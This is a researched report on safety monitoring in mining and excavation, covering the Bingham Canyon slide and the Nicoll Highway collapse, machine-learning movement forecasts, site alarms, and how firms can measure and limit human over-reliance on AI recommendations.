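The mine had several ways to check the warning. *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide* (Williams, Ross and colleagues, 2019), written by a team that included mine staff, credits the accurate timing to independent radar and prism systems that engineers could compare. Rio Tinto (2014) counts nine layers of protection, beginning with more than 800 employees trained to look for signs of movement. An engineer who doubted one radar could check the prisms instead of having to choose between trusting the radar and trusting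 a theory about why it was wrong.

The forecast of the slide's size was much less accurate. The slide covered 95% of the pit floor, according to Rio Tinto's presentation, which also gives a figure of 10% that appears to be the expected coverage. The slide damaged or destroyed three large shovels and 13 or 14 haul trucks, depending on the account. Early estimates in the local news put the total cost at nearly $1 billion. The mine had evacuated the whole pit, which probably saved lives. If it had cleared only the area it expected the slide to cover, anyone working elsewhere on the pit floor would have been in the slide's path.

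According to Brad Ross, who led the mine's later geotechnical studies, the team had long experience of smaller, more familiar kinds of failure and expected another one (Petley, 2017, *The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure*). Instead, an upper block of rock pushed a lower one out of the way, and the debris travelled faster and further. Ross thought outside experts might have questioned the team's assumption, but he also doubted that anyone could have foreseen such an extreme event.

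A comparison with landslides elsewhere might have helped. *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data* (2014) finds that the slide's travel distance of about 2,950 metres was within the range expected for its volume, based on other slides around the world. The mine's own failures were the wrong group to compare it with. However, large slides worldwide vary so much that they would have given only a wide range of travel distances, and the mine had also underestimated the volume.

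Better satellite analysis might have corrected the volume estimate. In 2010 a university project found movement near the top of the wall, and the mine responded by inspecting the area and adding prisms. When Williams and colleagues reprocessed the old images with newer methods, the outline of the area moving in 2008 and 2009 broadly matched that of the eventual slide, although the pattern was easier to recognise because they already knew where to look. The images were little help in predicting when the slide would happen, because winter conditions and fast movement obscured the final acceleration.

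After the Bingham Canyon slide, the geologist Jeffrey Moore told NASA Earth Observatory that the right monitoring can forecast the time of such failures "with reasonable accuracy". That slide supports his claim, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the slopes that accelerated and then stopped, which rarely make the news. Bakken and colleagues report that the mine now considers how far a slide might travel when deciding how to respond.

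Thermal cameras filmed the slope at the mine for about four days before a failure of 19 million tonnes in May 2021. Schafer, Bakken and colleagues found that rockfalls became exponentially more frequent during that time. This increase is a useful second warning, but it can't be used by itself to predict the date of a failure, because an exponential curve has no end point like the zero on an inverse-velocity plot.

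### Nicoll Highway

Engineers in Singapore had plenty of readings but kept digging a 30-metre-deep excavation for a metro line, which collapsed beside the Nicoll Highway on 20 April 2004 and killed four people. The Singapore government's summary of the official findings, *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), reports that the designers had used a soil model that overestimated the strength of the clay. They had also under-designed the connections between the struts and the walers, the horizontal beams that spread the struts' force along the wall. Together with construction errors, this left the strut and waler system about half as strong as it should have been.

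According to Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, the walls repeatedly moved past the levels that were supposed to trigger a design review, and the project relaxed the alarm level twice. The project justified each change with a back analysis, in which engineers adjust a model until it reproduces the instrument readings and then use it to predict the next stage. Done well, this is a normal part of the observational method. Here the engineers reduced the assumed soil strength until the model matched the largest wall movement, but it still didn't match the shape of the bent wall, which showed that the wall itself was in distress.

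The adjusted model for Nicoll Highway didn't match the measurements from the struts either. It predicted higher strut forces, but the measured forces were low. In April, the force in one of the monitored struts fell while the walls were still moving closer together. Strut forces help explain why a wall has moved more than predicted. If a wall moves 150 mm where the designer predicted 100, the soil could be pushing 50% harder or the supports could be a third less stiff, but only the harder-pushing soil would raise the strut forces by half. Endicott concludes that a correct back analysis would have identified a problem with the struts.

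The strut alarms couldn't detect this because the project had set them only for overload. The first alarm was set at 50% of the design force, and the monitored strut at the lowest level never exceeded 35%, so a support that was failing to hold the wall looked very safe. If the project had also set a lower limit, the low force would have triggered an alarm.

The exact percentages are doubtful. *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), the Committee of Inquiry's interim report, said that the contractor and the client had relied extensively on strut readings that turned out to be wrong. However, Tunnels & Tunnelling reports that all parties later agreed on the trends of the forces, if not their sizes. The trends alone should have prompted someone to inspect the struts.

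On the morning of the collapse, staff saw walers buckling at the lowest levels. The site engineer checked the computer and was reassured to see that the strut forces were below their alarm levels. One strut failed shortly after 9 a.m., but the nearest strut with instruments was about 12 metres away. For six hours, workers heard loud "thung" sounds from the steel. By 1 p.m. one wall had moved more than 400 mm. Nobody ordered work to stop. The order to evacuate came in mid-afternoon, and the excavation collapsed at about 3:30.

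Frequent exceedances had probably made each one seem less serious. Tunnels & Tunnelling reported that a speaker at a meeting of British engineers said about 70% of the project's 31 inclinometers had passed their predicted values. In a letter correcting the magazine's account of his own remarks, published by World Construction Network, Richard Davies, an expert for the client, said that large movements had also occurred elsewhere on the project and had affected people's attitudes. If 22 walls pass their limits and stay up, a manager may conclude that the limits are too strict. But all 22 could share the same design error, in which case their survival is weak evidence that the next wall will stay up.

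About three months before the collapse, a professor also warned that the project was using the soil model wrongly, and the client's senior technical staff agreed that the problem was severe. Endicott writes that senior managers took no action.

The experts still disagreed about how the collapse began. David Hight, appointed by the contractor, argued that the design errors did not make the collapse inevitable. He thought the strut forces were steady until the posts supporting the struts moved vertically relative to the walls, which made a weakened connection give way. If he is right, nobody could have calculated the date of the collapse from the trend in the forces. Stopping work when the walls passed their limits would have protected the crew whether or not he is right.

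The committee wrote that a back analysis used to justify continuing work becomes "a treacherous contrivance". In its interim report, it recommended that senior managers stop the work when readings pass the agreed levels and resume it only after reducing the risk. The client began requiring site staff to report such readings immediately to a committee that included senior staff, and hiring monitoring firms itself so the contractor no longer chose who measured its work.

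### What machine-learning forecasts add

A machine-learning model can use much more information than a straight line fitted to four readings. To predict settlement above a tunnel, it might combine past settlement with the soil type and the speed and pressure of the tunnelling machine. It might also use the depth of the next dig for a retaining wall, or rainfall for a slope. The main benefit is more time to prepare. If the model predicts on Monday that a wall will pass its trigger level on Friday, the crew can bring props to the site before they are needed.

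Such models can also separate dangerous movements from harmless ones. A 20-metre steel beam lengthens by about 2.4 mm when it warms by 10°C, which can hide a 1 mm movement from another cause. A model that has learned the effect of temperature can subtract it. Engineers can easily check whether heat caused a movement, because such a movement should reverse when the steel cools.

A high accuracy score does not show that a model can predict movement. Suppose a wall moves 1 mm a day for 100 days, and each day's forecast for tomorrow is today's position. That forecast never predicts any movement and is wrong by 1 mm every day, yet it scores 0.999 on R², a common measure of fit for which 1 is perfect. The same method would still score about 0.97 when forecasting five days ahead. A buyer should ask how well the model predicts the change in position over the time the site needs to respond, and how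 much better it does than this method or extending a straight line through past readings.

As with injury predictions, the test should also use a site that was not in the model's training data. Results from one soft clay may not carry over to another, and they are very weak evidence of how the model will perform in rock.

A bigger problem is that nearly all the excavations in any firm's records stayed up. A model trained on them learns how walls move when the supports work. It could predict the movement of hundreds of ordinary walls to the nearest millimetre and have learned nothing about how a wall moves when a waler buckles. The model is still valuable because a reading far from its forecast means the wall is no longer behaving like those in the records, and someone should find out why.

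Frequent retraining can remove that signal. Suppose a wall that should move 1 mm a day starts to move 3 mm. The forecast from a model fixed before the dig will be 20 mm out after ten days, which is hard to miss. A model retrained every night will soon predict 3 mm a day and appear accurate again. Retraining then automatically repeats the mistake made at Nicoll Highway, which was to change the model until the measurements looked normal. Firms can prevent this by keeping the original forecast on the same chart as the updated one.

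### Measured and predicted exceedances

A predicted exceedance calls for a different response from a measured one, because the forecast might be wrong, whereas a measured exceedance means that the ground has already moved further than the team agreed to accept.

A prediction can justify reading the instruments more often, moving equipment or stopping early. The team should look at the forecast's range as well as its middle. If a model predicts that a wall will move 37 mm, with a typical error of 4 mm, there is still about a 23% chance that the movement will pass a 40 mm trigger. If people are working under the wall, a firm may reasonably decide that this risk is enough to keep them out.

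When a reading exceeds a trigger level, the team should take the planned action even if the forecast is reassuring. The team chose that level when it had time to think and was under no pressure to continue work. If a forecast can overrule the trigger, the trigger will fail exactly when the model is wrong, and an unexpected reading is one of the best signs that the model is wrong.

A model can help find broken sensors. If a single prism jumps 30 mm while its neighbours and the radar show no movement, the most likely cause is a loose prism. But someone still has to inspect it from a safe place, and the crew should stay out until that is done, which might delay work by two hours. Deleting the reading because it doesn't fit would avoid the delay, but it could also remove the first sign of a local failure.

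A trigger level can reasonably be revised if the original calculation contained a mistake or the designer was too cautious. The explanation for the change should fit the readings from all the instruments and what people can see on site, and an engineer who isn't responsible for the schedule should check it. Work should stay stopped until that check is complete, because lifting a restriction needs stronger evidence than adding one.

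### Cameras and proximity alerts

Site cameras and proximity alarms apply the same chain to people, with seconds instead of days to respond. Image-recognition software can detect a missing helmet, a person in a closed area or a pedestrian near a vehicle. Other systems use radio tags on workers or radar on the machine. Each type misses different things. A camera can't see a person behind a stack of pipes, and a tag system doesn't detect a visitor without a tag. A camera may detect a harness but not show whether the worker has clipped it to something that will hold.

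The trigger level for a proximity alarm is a distance that depends on the vehicle's speed. At 10 km/h, a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in the two seconds that the system and the driver might need to react, and then about 1.3 metres while braking firmly. The total is about 7 metres, so an alarm at 5 metres would be too late. At 20 km/h the total is about 16 metres. Extending the zone from 7 metres to 16 makes its area about five times as large, so on a crowded site the driver could get about five times as many alerts.

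Most of those alerts will be correct but useless. A signaller guiding a reversing truck has to stand near it, so the alarm will sound each time. These alerts don't count as false detections, but the driver learns to ignore them just the same. Separate routes for vehicles and pedestrians would remove many of these alerts and much of the danger.

Cameras also produce false alarms, because they check so many images. A camera that analyses five images a second for ten hours checks 180,000. If the software wrongly reports a hazard in one image in a thousand, that is 180 false alerts a day. Eight cameras would produce 1,440, or more than two a minute. Requiring the software to detect the hazard in several images in a row removes brief errors but delays the warning. This doesn't help much with glare or a high-visibility jacket hanging on a fence, which will cause the same error in every image.

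A site manager can judge the system better by knowing how many alerts arrive in a shift, how many needed action and how many dangerous events the system missed. An error rate per image is of little use for this. Finding the misses takes deliberate work. A safety adviser can move a dummy into the danger zone at different times, including at dusk and in rain, and record whether the alarm sounds. Even if it sounds in all of fifty attempts, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The firm should also agree in advance who reads the alerts, because a stored alert that nobody opened may later be evidence in court.

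A system that usually works can make a site more dangerous if supervisors start to rely on it in place of other safeguards. Automation bias may lead them to send the signaller to another job or stop checking the mirrors. A fall in alerts can also mislead them. It might mean that workers are keeping their distance, or that the system is missing them because the lens is dirty or they have left their tags in the cabin.

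An alarm that relies on a driver's reaction would not count as a direct control in a high-energy control assessment, because it doesn't protect anyone if the driver makes a mistake. Automatic braking comes closer to qualifying, but only for people it detects. A solid barrier between the pedestrian route and the vehicles works in the dark and needs no reaction from anyone, so a site that can install one should do so before relying on an alarm.

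## What it takes for human judgement to stay in control

Most predictive models help only if someone judges their output well, so firms usually have a named person sign off on the decision. The signature shows who is accountable, but that person may have had no real chance to decide differently.

In November 2026, Evotix, a safety-software vendor, and its research partner, What Works Institute, published a survey of 135 safety leaders in North America and Europe. Among those whose organisations used AI output for safety decisions, 97% said that a person reviews it before anyone acts on it. Only 44% said that reviewers have explicit authority to disagree and record the disagreement. Without that authority, a reviewer who thinks the software is wrong cannot know in advance whether disagreeing is allowed.

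### Conditions a firm can check

A person is in control of a decision if they can change it and have good grounds for knowing when they should. This kind of control requires five things.

| Condition | How a firm can check it |
|---|---|
| Authority to overrule the model | The procedure names the person and what they can stop, and others obey when they do |
| Enough time | The time available for each output is at least as long as a proper check takes |
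| Evidence independent of the model | The person can point to a reading, document or inspection that would reveal a wrong output |
| Competence to judge that evidence | The person makes good decisions on test cases without the model |
| No penalty for disagreeing | People who stopped work and turned out to be wrong have kept their bonuses, shifts and standing |

These conditions are a practical version of those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A firm can't inspect anyone's intentions, but it can find out whether people are penalised under its targets for stopping work. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where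 everyone ignores the overseer by default.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A firm that gives a supervisor no time or evidence to check a forecast therefore has little basis for blaming the supervisor when the forecast is wrong.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. The EDPS, the data protection regulator for EU institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to overrule a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, but had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides.

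Penalties for disagreeing are often informal. In Draeger Safety UK's *Workers sound alarm on major industrial disaster risk as 'near misses' increase* (2026), a survey commissioned by a maker of safety equipment, 51% of respondents believed employers see people who raise safety concerns as troublemakers. A supervisor who stops a concrete pour and turns out to be wrong may face only jokes at the next meeting, but still be slower to stop the next pour.

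If one of the conditions fails, the reviewer is merely signing off rather than exercising judgement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies the same distinction to decisions about people, saying that a decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies automated results without influencing them. Counting overrides is not enough to tell whether a reviewer is exercising judgement, because one who approved all of the last 500 recommendations may have had an excellent model or may not have read them.

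### Three hundred alerts, or one colour

Suppose a supervisor gets 300 camera alerts in a ten-hour shift and has two hours to deal with them. That leaves 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, because someone has to go and look, the supervisor can check 24 alerts and must accept or dismiss the other 276 without checking them. If six of the 300 are serious but look the same as the rest, a random 24 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the six.

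This supervisor may have full authority to stop the site but isn't in control of most of these decisions. Asking the supervisor to be more careful won't help, because checking the other 276 alerts would take 23 more hours. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during a review. It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Another option is to let the software choose the 24 most urgent alerts for review, treat its handling of the rest as automatic, and make sure physical controls cover the hazards nobody will check.

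An engineer may have all morning to review a retaining wall but see only "amber" on her screen. In the basement example from the previous section, amber covered movements from 25 to 35 mm. The wall could be steady at 26 mm or accelerating at 34 mm, which call for very different decisions. She has the authority, time and competence to overrule the score, but "amber" alone gives her no basis for doing so.

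Showing the engineer the readings behind the score would help her catch an error in the model's calculations but not a faulty sensor, because she and the model would be relying on the same bad data. To catch a faulty sensor, she needs evidence the model doesn't use, such as readings from a second type of instrument or a look at the struts. The buckling walers at Nicoll Highway were this kind of evidence, but the engineer there took reassurance from the computer instead.

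### Measuring reliance with four counts

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A firm can measure all three by sorting past recommendations into four groups, based on whether each was right and whether it was followed. In this example, an engineer reviews 200 recommendations on whether a piece of equipment needs an inspection.

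| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Advice wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

She followed 24 of the model's 40 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejected 20 of its 160 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 12.5%. Overall, she followed 82% of the advice and 80% of it was right. Those totals look like a sensible match, so a manager who looked only at them would miss that she caught fewer than half of the model's errors.

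She also made 156 right decisions (140 + 16), when following the model every time would have given her 160. With only two options, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and only 16 of her 36 were right.

If she writes down her own answer before seeing the model's, the firm can also tell whether the advice changed her mind. Suppose she was right 144 times on her own: 120 times when the advice was right and 24 times when it was wrong. Researchers then use two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

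$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, advice right, right in the end}}{\text{wrong at first, advice right}} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, advice wrong, right in the end}}{\text{right at first, advice wrong}} = \frac{16}{24} = 67\%$$

After seeing the model's recommendations, she corrected 20 wrong answers and abandoned 8 right ones, which raised her number of right answers from 144 to 156. She followed 24 wrong recommendations, but in 16 of those cases she had already made the same mistake. Better training or evidence might help with those 16, while only the other 8 errors came from deferring to the model.

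The counts should include times when the model gave no warning, because people can take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't alert them. Random visits to low-scoring projects can reveal omission errors that a review of alerts can't.

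Asking people how much they trust the model is much easier than measuring reliance directly, but it doesn't show how much they rely on the model. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people can report high trust in a system without relying on it appropriately. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

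### Experiments in construction

Few experiments have tested construction workers or managers with AI advice, and those mostly measure things other than whether people catch its errors. *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* gave four groups versions of a tool for assessing the safety of scaffolding designs that differed in how much the tool did automatically and how openly it showed its reasoning. The study measured trust, workload and awareness with questionnaires and recordings of brain activity, and asked participants what they thought of the tool.

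Participants trusted the more transparent versions significantly more and had better opinions of them, while the level of automation made no significant difference. More trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it. These results don't show whether participants could tell a safe scaffold from a dangerous one, or whether transparency helped them notice when the tool was wrong.

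In *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction*, Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh (2025) measured how 105 students with construction backgrounds behaved while laying bricks in mixed reality, which combines real tools with a simulated site. Drones flew in to inspect the work, announce design changes or deliver mortar. Each student did two seven-minute tasks, one with an assistant that announced approaching drones by sound and on a display, and one without it. They varied the order of the tasks so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

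With the assistant, students noticed drones after an average of 7.3 seconds instead of 13.3, but their productivity fell by 28%, from 22.2 bricks a minute to 16.1. The higher rate seems impossible, since it would mean laying a heavy block with hand-applied mortar every 2.7 seconds. The figures may be totals for the whole task, in which case the 28% drop would still hold. The students rated the assistant as useful and hardly distracting. Chang and colleagues suggest that once students knew a drone was coming, the drone itself distracted them.

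Six seconds could matter a great deal near a reversing excavator, and a site might well accept slower bricklaying in return. But a crew that loses a quarter of its output will be under pressure to switch off or ignore the assistant. The study measured attention to drones, not injuries, and did not report how students handled false or missing warnings.

An earlier bricklaying experiment, apparently Chang, Borowiak and Hasanzadeh (2023), did include robot errors. The errors reduced participants' trust, but under time pressure participants tended to trust the faulty robots again, sometimes too much, and paid less attention to their surroundings. That is a good reason to check the time condition during a project's busiest week rather than during the pilot.

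The evidence from working professionals comes from surveys. *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0* (Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs of automation bias among construction professionals. In hypothetical scenarios, those with a stronger sense of accountability were more likely to verify automated recommendations. Accountability may encourage checking, or careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. In a US survey by the National Safety Council (2026), 65% of 1,053 professionals named over-reliance as a key risk of AI, but this measures their concern rather than how often over-reliance happens.

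### Experiments in other fields

Researchers in medicine and computing have tested the combination of people and AI far more often. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The engineer in the example above showed the same pattern, getting 144 answers right alone and 156 with the model, while the model alone got 160.

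Their later analysis covers only generative AI and has a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are the better guide to a risk score. In both analyses, results varied widely between experiments, and neither average predicts what will happen at a particular firm.

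Studies that deliberately include wrong advice show how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

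The gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, and few firms would buy a product with a 30% error rate. Still, ten correct answers in a row seem to have been enough to make experts accept wrong ones, and most vendors' demonstrations include at least that many.

The harm can also be much smaller. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, recorded participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would raise average accuracy unless it was wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. Students' accuracy fell more when the AI was wrong, by 9.6 points.

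People can also rely on AI too little. In a 2025 study cited in the pilot with nurses, 223 dermatologists mostly kept their own answers rather than relying on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. A firm that assumes its staff trust AI too much may therefore train them to reject good advice.

These percentages may not hold on a building site. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and a wrong answer in an experiment rarely has consequences for the participant. A site engineer has more experience and faces far more serious consequences, but must also keep to a programme.

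### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to judge a case without the model, and they may lose that ability if they always see the model's output first. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports evidence from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI came into routine use, the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The figures compare two periods, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall.

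Construction has no comparable measurement. Geotechnical engineers who read inclinometer plots every day learn what an odd one looks like. Engineers who only investigate flagged plots would plausibly learn this more slowly or never. New staff may be the bigger concern, because they may never get the chance to acquire the skill.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes. Firms automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator can become less able to do this checking with each year that the machine does the task.

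HSE's ThinkSHARP project is now studying how AI is changing mental work in critical infrastructure and the process industries, which are close to construction. The project covers cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to do thinking that a person would otherwise do. A March 2026 HSE bulletin invited engineering and safety professionals to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey by 17 April, with the option of a later interview. The UK's AI safety institute, AISI, funds the work.

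ThinkSHARP has not yet published results. Its survey should show which tasks people have handed over to software, but people are poor judges of skills they no longer use. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people without the software over several years. Firms can do this on a small scale, and the EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the system. For example, twice a year an engineer could assess the previous month's wall readings with the model's forecasts hidden. If her accuracy falls between tests, she needs more practice without the model.

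### Which remedies work

Having people record their own judgement first is one of the better-supported remedies. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. However, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that it increases under-reliance while reducing over-reliance, presumably because people defend answers they have written down.

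Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's does not fully protect them from wrong advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for an initial answer, and people in them still followed wrong advice. Wrong advice hurt the performance of the radiography participants, who answered first, much less than that of the mammogram readers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the order of the steps. A firm should probably adopt the practice anyway, because it takes only a minute or two and is the only way to calculate RAIR and RSR.

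*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a more radical version in which some people never saw the model's answers. The study used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, 46 of which it got right. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but no more accurate on the other 76. A separate group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing any model answers. This removed most of the temptation to follow the model but also most of the benefit, as the group's accuracy stayed close to that of people working alone on both sets of questions.

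Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they are also one of the weakest. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with them and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations accompanied by simple, readable explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of their treatment choices.

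The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Both findings could be true if explanations mainly make people more likely to accept advice, which improves results when the advice is usually right. An explanation is more useful as a safeguard if it names something a person can check. For example, "high risk because the wall moved 9 mm since Tuesday" gives an engineer a specific reading to check, unlike "high risk because of recent movement trends".

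There is surprisingly little evidence that showing a model's uncertainty reduces over-reliance. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing the AI's confidence, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with no effect. Forecasts should still include the uncertainty, because a manager can't decide how many props to order without knowing how far out the forecast could be.

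Planted errors are mainly a way to measure reliance. The EDPS checklist recommends inserting false anomalies where this can't harm anyone, and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. It cites no trial showing that this makes people more careful. On a site, it is safest to plant errors in a copy of the system or in past cases, since a false "safe to enter" must never reach a crew. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% range for the true catch rate is 48% to 85%, so a firm needs to combine several rounds before drawing conclusions about one person. The measured rate will also overstate how well people normally do if they know they are being tested.

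A second reviewer helps if the two work separately. In the earlier example, the engineer missed 60% of wrong recommendations. If a colleague misses the same share independently, both will miss 36%, so together they will catch 64% of the errors instead of 40%. If the colleague sees her approval first and always agrees, they will still catch only 40%. Two engineers looking at the same amber square will also tend to miss the same errors, so it would be better for one of them to inspect the wall itself.

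Adding a second reviewer also increases under-reliance. If either reviewer can reject a recommendation, together they reject about 23% of right recommendations, up from 12.5% with one reviewer. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improved reliance, but for routine forecasts a firm may not want to pay for a second review when most of the recommendations it rejects are right.

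### When the model is the better judge

If a model is more accurate than the people who check it, letting them overrule it can make decisions worse. The evidence for this is strong. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

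| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

The argument applies to a firm's own decisions if someone has shown that the model is more accurate on comparable new cases, if the people know nothing that the model doesn't, and if the two kinds of error do about equal harm. Forecasts of cost and duration often come close to meeting these conditions. A project manager who trims every forecast by 10% is probably being optimistic rather than using information the model lacks. The firm can save the model's forecast, the manager's adjusted forecast and the actual result, and compare them after 50 or 100 adjustments. If the adjustments made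 the forecasts worse, it makes sense to allow them only for a specific fact that the model lacked, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

People on site often know more than the model. A supervisor can see a cracked weld or hear a prop creak, and accuracy figures from past projects don't account for that. A wrong all-clear can also do far more harm than an unnecessary stop. Suppose a model clears 1,000 entries to an excavation and is wrong about 5. A supervisor objects to 50 of those entries and is right about 3. Acting on the objections reduces the share of correct decisions from 99.5% to 95.1%, but it keeps a crew out of danger three times, with about 16 unnecessary stops for each.

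Overruling a model's warnings can raise the share of correct decisions and still put a crew in danger. If the model gives 50 warnings, of which 5 are right, and the supervisor dismisses 40, of which only one was right, the share of correct decisions rises from 10% to 86%, because the supervisor has dismissed 39 false warnings and accepted 4 correct ones. But one crew has gone to work beside a hazard that the model had detected.

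Who may overrule a model should therefore depend on whether doing so makes the decision more or less cautious. Anyone on site should be able to stop work that a model has cleared, even if most of their objections are mistaken. Only someone who has independent evidence and meets all five conditions should be able to dismiss a warning. The supervisor with 300 alerts does not meet all five. When only money is at stake, the decision should usually follow the manager's or the model's forecast, whichever the records show to be more accurate.

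If the model is better at a task, people can also do a different task instead of repeating it. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results in experiments that divided the work between people and AI, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. A model can compare 4,000 instrument readings every night, so the engineer's morning is better used inspecting the struts and checking whether the model's assumptions still match what the crew has built.

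## Setting limits on reliance when harm is physical or cannot be undone

Before dismissing a warning that an excavation might collapse, a supervisor needs some idea of how small a probability is small enough to ignore. Decision theory offers a simple threshold. A firm should act when the probability of the event (p), multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (L), is greater than the cost of acting (C):

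$$p \times L > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The avoidable loss, L, includes only harm that the action would prevent. An evacuation saves the crew but not the retaining wall, so the cost of a new wall is not part of L.

### Evacuating an excavation

Suppose five people work at the bottom of an excavation and a collapse would kill all of them. Sending them out for half a day costs £10,000 in idle labour and machinery. If the firm values preventing a death at £2m, roughly the figure that British government departments use in cost-benefit analysis, the avoidable loss is £10m and the threshold is 0.1%. Other assumptions move it up or down:

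| Situation | Threshold for evacuating |
|---|---|
| Five people, all of whom would die; evacuation costs £10,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, but a collapse would kill half of those present on average | 0.2% |
| One person, who would die | 0.5% |
| Five people, all of whom would die; evacuation costs £1,000 because they have other work nearby | 0.01% |

A manager who hears that the chance of a collapse is "only 1%" should evacuate in all four cases.

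If a firm evacuates an excavation whenever the probability of collapse within half a day is exactly 0.1%, 999 of every 1,000 evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. This caution is reasonable because that is a very high risk. An excavation that stayed at that level for 500 half-days, about a year of work, would have a 39% chance of collapsing. Ordinary excavations are much safer, so a well-calibrated model should seldom predict a risk that high.

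The calculation is for deciding in advance how a site will respond to forecasts. If the wall has passed its trigger level, the crew should take the agreed action without first calculating the value of their lives.

### Testing for a risk of one in a thousand

A 0.1% threshold is useful only if the firm can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Suppose a model clears excavations for entry, and the firm wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the cleared excavations collapse. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases:

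$$0.999^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

The firm needs about 3,000 comparable cases without a collapse to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If there is one collapse, it needs about 4,700. A contractor with 30 deep excavations a year would take a century to reach 3,000. After ten years without a collapse, it could rule out only rates above 1%, ten times the threshold.

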